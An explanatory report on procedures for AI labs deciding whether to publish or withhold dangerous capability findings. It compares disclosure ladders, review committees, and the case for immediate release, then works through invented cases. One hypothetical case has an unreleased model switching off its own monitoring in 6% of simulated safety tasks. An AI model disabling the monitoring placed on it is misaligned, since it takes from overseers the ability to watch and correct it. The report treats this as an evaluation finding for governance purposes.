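The law leaves most decisions about publishing capability findings to the labs. Researchers have proposed several procedures for making these decisions, and most would let a lab temporarily withhold a dangerous detail if it says it is doing so and explains why. The proposals differ on who should approve the secrecy and how much readers should trust a result that nobody outside the lab has checked.

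### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) was an early attempt to give the whole field common rules. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, made two recommendations to each of three audiences.

| Group | What the Partnership asked of them |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report a paper's contribution, purpose, likely consequences and use of computing power; discuss consequences routinely with colleagues |
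| Research leaders | Review consequences early, while a project can still change; praise staff who point out possible harms |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how seriously authors have considered consequences; send risky papers to a separate review |

The separate review matters most for capability findings. Experts from several disciplines would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish as it stood and look for a safer way to publish it, such as redacting parts, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership warned conferences not to rely only on authors' accounts of the danger, because authors who fear rejection will play it down.

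Conferences have adopted some of this, though they mostly followed NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020, a year before the Partnership's paper, and Vishwarupe and colleagues report that other major conferences later adopted its rules. But labs now release most capability findings in their own documents, which no conference reviews.

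### The disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) gives a more detailed procedure, with four levels of disclosure. It covers claims about safety, but its rules for withholding material would also suit capability findings.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| 0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
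| 1: Public with redactions | The same, without prompts, weights or attack details that would add to someone's capabilities |
| 2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
| 3: Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or a defense exists |

Navaie wants to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a dangerous ability. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to make the drug. This is harder in AI, because a transcript of a model breaking into software is evidence of the ability and also shows how to reproduce the attack.

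Researchers who want to restrict something must convene a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. The committee completes a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
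- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what condition, to reconsider

The committee has reason to refuse a restriction if any part of the case for it is missing, so the burden of proof falls on those who want secrecy. The committee members sign a public log entry that gives the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Outsiders can challenge the decision before a new committee, at least half of whose members must have had no part in the original decision.

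Navaie describes this proposal as well specified but not validated, and a trial with a real conference, funder or lab is the last of four planned stages. So far he has mainly tested whether people can score papers consistently against his principles. Two people who separately scored three papers agreed on 83% of the scores, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the rules improve research. He has slightly better evidence that something needs to change. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim.

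### Delayed publication with notice

Level 3 of the ladder is delayed publication with notice. The lab immediately announces that it has a result and explains why it is withholding the details. The dated notice lets defenders start preparing and protects the lab's claim to be first. Anthropic came close to this in April, when it published cryptographic fingerprints of unpatched software flaws and promised details once developers had fixed them.

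The December joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography was another partial example.

| What Navaie's procedure requires | What the companies provided |
|---|---|
| Notice that a restriction exists | Yes |
| The kinds of material withheld | Yes: their methods and exact discovery timelines |
| A reason, including who could misuse the material | Only by implication: defenders need time to change their systems |
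| Names of the people who decided | No, only that the companies had consulted the US government closely |
| A date or condition for review | No |

The two companies set no review date, though they could easily have done so. Both plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, so they could have promised to reconsider that July. They could still have decided not to publish then if too many other organisations were exposed.

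The lack of notice did harm in the weeks before the statement. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports rumours that AI companies were withholding such discoveries. Much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that labs were almost certainly holding back "bombshells" and that some of the algorithms would break cryptography in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week of conflicting warnings that followed, which unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements. If they had agreed on a notice in advance, they could have issued it together on the first day.

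But a notice can also alert attackers. In the earlier exposure example, a notice was better than silence only if attackers would otherwise have found the weakness within 24 months. If others are unlikely to make a finding soon, perhaps even the notice should wait. Navaie assumes that disclosing a restriction and its basic rationale won't defeat the restriction's purpose, which is usually but not always true.

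### The case for immediate release

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, took the opposite approach in September. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and instructions to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimated that reviewing it all would take months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they released everything unedited.

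They gave four reasons for not waiting:

1. What the experiment shows about AI agents matters more than any single result.
2. The implications reach every field that produces and checks results. Publishing only the reviewed part would hide the rest, whereas a full release lets others judge both the results and the reviewing.
3. Agents will disrupt the system of scientific credit, which is already losing credibility, and it is better for this to happen openly.
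4. People notice new abilities late and often use them quietly, so institutions can't adapt. One model that produced some of the results had been public for almost two months before the researchers tried it this way.

Gusev and Bernal Neira accepted that others would find errors in work with their names on it, and that some journals would refuse drafts that were already public. They thought polishing results before release made sense when results were scarce.

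Their case for publishing their own findings is strong. They used models that anyone could buy, so secrecy would have kept little from an attacker, and a theorem about optimization is unlikely to hurt anybody. But where a correct result could be dangerous, they want a check on whether anyone should produce or release it.

Their fourth reason is even stronger for a frontier lab. If specialists took two months to notice what a public model could do, they are unlikely to notice what an unreleased one can do unless the lab tells them. Their second reason also applies, because a lab that publishes only its successes doesn't show how often its models fail. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so releasing raw output would help them less than it helps readers of the Purdue work.

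### A procedure in six steps

These proposals fit together fairly well, because they deal with different parts of the decision. A lab could proceed as follows:

1. **Classify the finding.** It may concern a general ability, a specific weakness that someone can fix, or the lab's own safeguards.
2. **Judge who gains from each depth of disclosure.** For the existence of the finding, the headline result, the evidence, the test method and the model, the lab asks what attackers, defenders, rivals and the public could each do with it.
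3. **Choose recipients and a date.** Those who can reduce the harm should usually hear first.
4. **Record the reason.** The lab states what it is withholding and whether the reason is safety or business.
5. **Let someone outside the lab see the withheld part.** That person reports whether the evidence supports the published claim and whether the reason for secrecy is sound.
6. **Set a date for review.** The lab also names events that would bring the review forward, such as a patch or a rival's publication.

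Sharing a finding with selected recipients before publication can be useful even when the finding is safe to publish. Anthropic shared its July attack on the HAWK signature scheme with the US government and industry partners before publishing it, although the attack threatened no system in use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

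How much an outside checker needs to see depends on the finding. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs real messages. A lab could prove it had such an attack without sharing the code, by forging signatures for keys the checker had just created. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the lab's claim.

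The volume of findings is a bigger practical problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential panel for safety claims at NeurIPS that would at first handle at most five papers per cycle. Claude Mythos Preview generated reports of thousands of serious software flaws within weeks. No committee could consider each one, so a lab would need standing rules for common kinds of finding and a committee to approve the rules and decide exceptions.

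### Three invented findings

Suppose a lab makes three discoveries in one month. Its unreleased model completes 60% of a set of long research projects, up from 35% for the previous model. The model also finds a flaw in a file-compression library that runs on hundreds of millions of phones. In a safety test, it switches off its own monitoring in 12 of 200 simulated tasks (6%), above the lab's limit of 1%.

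| | Jump in research ability | Software flaw | Poor safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears at once | Government evaluators | The library's maintainers | Government evaluators, and labs with similar monitoring |
| What the public gets, and when | Scores, number of attempts and kinds of failure, within a month | Nothing specific until a patch is out, then the flaw and how the model found it | The failure rate and number of runs, within a month and before any release |
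| What the lab withholds | The test projects, and how it trained the model | Everything that identifies the library | Transcripts that show how the model got round the monitoring |
| Who checks the withheld part | Evaluators who can run the test | The maintainers | Evaluators who can read every transcript |
| When the lab reviews the decision | After three months, or on release | After 90 days, or when most phones have the patch | When it has tested a repair, or after 60 days |

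Attackers gain little from the research score, because they can't use the model. Rivals learn that such a jump is possible, and the race models differ on whether that makes competition more dangerous. Governments can't respond to an ability they don't know about, which seems a good enough reason to publish the score. That reason doesn't extend to the training method, which the lab should record as a trade secret unless it really believes that faster rivals would be dangerous. In that case, it should show the outside checker its evidence. Withholding the test projects is easier to defend, because future models could learn the answers from them.

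For the software flaw, the lab should delay even the notice, because naming the library would tell attackers where to look and only the maintainers need to know. The lab can deposit a fingerprint of its report to prove the date later. Ninety days is a common deadline in computer security, but volunteers may miss it if they have many other reports to handle. The outside reviewer could then grant an extension, so that the lab doesn't expose users by publishing before a fix or postpone publication indefinitely. The general finding, that the model is good at discovering such flaws, needs a separate decision, and the lab could publish it much sooner.

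A decision to withhold the safety result deserves the most suspicion, because that is the result the lab gains most from keeping quiet. The failure rate is 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 3.5% to 10%, so the lab can't plausibly blame bad luck for exceeding the 1% limit. Publishing the rate would give attackers almost no help, but the transcripts might help someone defeat the same monitoring, so the lab can reasonably withhold them until it has a fix. If it retrains the model and the next test goes better, it should publish both results. Otherwise it could repeat the test until the model passed and publish only that result.

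Gusev and Bernal Neira's arguments support publishing the research score at once, perhaps with the model's raw output. Navaie would want independent checking before anyone relied on it. The lab can satisfy both positions by publishing early and labeling the result "not yet checked". Gusev and Bernal Neira also want every claim labeled with its verification status.

The proposals conflict more seriously over the safety test. Under Navaie's ladder, a lab can satisfy the transparency rule by registering a restriction and its reason, although a separate rule calls for independent verification of major safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues tie restriction to verification. If nobody outside the lab can examine the evidence, even in confidence, the lab may mention the claim only as background and may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Their rule works better here because it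 discourages secrecy without forcing the lab to reveal anything dangerous.

### Who may overrule the lab?

None of the proposals lets an outsider make a company publish. The Partnership suggested exploring an advisory body like the American board that advises on biology research with potential for misuse, but admitted that the board's record was unclear. In a dispute over bird-flu research, the board recommended redacting parts of the work, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the original advice would have been followed.

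AI now has at least one narrower body of this kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in September OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study, to help coordinate the release of more than 100 results from an internal model. The group advises on assessing and communicating mathematics, but it was not set up to decide whether a result is dangerous.

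Navaie's committee can refuse to approve a restriction. However, when the expertise is proprietary, a lab may replace the outside expert with its own safety team, and the "independent" reviewer need only be independent of the study, so all three members could be employees. A named outsider must take part if the claim is that a method reduces catastrophic risk, or if the lab uses the claim to justify releasing a model. A finding about general research ability might meet neither condition, so labs should also require a named outsider for findings about any capability that their own safety policies list as dangerous.

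The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would be more independent. Its five to seven members would be unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, serving three-year terms. They would not review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. But the panel would control only what NeurIPS accepts, so a lab could still post the same claim on its website.

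A government has more power, but it may have a reason to keep a finding secret for its own use, so it should not be the only outsider to see a withheld result.

Whether an outsider should be able to overrule a lab also depends on whether the lab wants to publish or withhold. A lab can publish a withheld attack later but can't take back a published one. This favors letting a reviewer delay publication briefly, and being more careful about letting one person force it. A reviewer should at least be able to announce disagreement with the lab's reasons without revealing the finding. METR had a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where it could disclose redactions and say whether they mattered. Such a statement would embarrass a lab with weak reasons for secrecy but do little harm to one with good reasons.

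### How to stop safety from becoming a pretext

The Partnership acknowledged in 2021 that outsiders can't easily tell a company's safety concerns from its wish to protect valuable technology. Navaie's form helps because a lab that is really guarding a trade secret will struggle to describe a plausible attacker. The committee members must also sign the description.

Navaie weakens this protection by using the same ladder for dangerous information and commercial secrets. Both are legitimate reasons to withhold, as he says, but a trade secret usually stops mattering sooner than a danger does, so the public log should state which reason applies to each item. If a lab gives both reasons, the reviewer should ask whether it would still withhold the item if it had no competitors.

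Some of Navaie's measures against cheating would also help. A lottery would choose some major claims for independent testing, so that a lab couldn't steer checkers towards its best work. Researchers would publish fingerprints of their files, which would reveal any later change. They would also have to disclose any access that outsiders lack, such as to an unreleased model, so that readers could discount the result.

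Review dates are easier to abuse, because a lab can keep renewing a restriction. Navaie lets outsiders contest a restriction that continues past its review date, but they may not know enough to argue. A better rule would end the restriction automatically unless a new committee, including at least one outsider, renewed it. Automatic publication would be reckless for findings such as a method of making a pathogen, so the most dangerous findings should get a full outside review when their restrictions lapse.

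The Partnership worried that its own recommendations might turn into box-ticking, be too slow for AI research or give people a false sense of security. It also pointed out that a detailed account of possible misuse could guide criminals. The public log should therefore give only the general reason, and the reviewers should get the full threat model.

### What binds a firm when its rivals do not follow?

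A lab that adopts these rules alone pays for reviews and paperwork, and may publish bad news that its rivals keep quiet. Navaie calls this a first-mover disadvantage and suggests three ways to reduce it:

- Conferences could make outside checks a condition of acceptance.
- Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.
- Regulators and government buyers could build the requirements into standards and contracts.

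Conferences have the least influence over frontier labs. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs still want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can infer something about a claim when a lab refuses to meet even a confidential standard. This argument is reasonable for a research paper but less convincing for a benchmark score on launch day, which customers will read whether or not a conference has approved it.

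Funders can't put much direct pressure on companies that spend billions of dollars of their own. They would do more good by funding outside checkers, who could then test the claims of every lab, including those that had not adopted the rules. But the checkers would still need access to unreleased models.

Contracts and regulation are more promising than voluntary rules because they would apply to all competitors at once. In the disclosure model, they would penalize labs for withholding findings, whereas a voluntary rule mostly discourages publishing. A government could refuse to buy a model unless its developer kept a public log of withheld findings and let an approved outsider inspect those findings. This condition would not affect a company that sells nothing to governments, and regulation would not bind a foreign developer outside the regulator's control.

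If two labs know of the same weakness and one publishes it, the other no longer protects anyone by withholding it. Labs in this position should therefore agree on a publication date, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done with their joint statement in December. A lab that withholds a finding also needs to know quickly if a rival publishes it or an open-weight model can reproduce it. If either happens, the lab should review its decision that day, because attackers then have the information and defenders may still be waiting for it.
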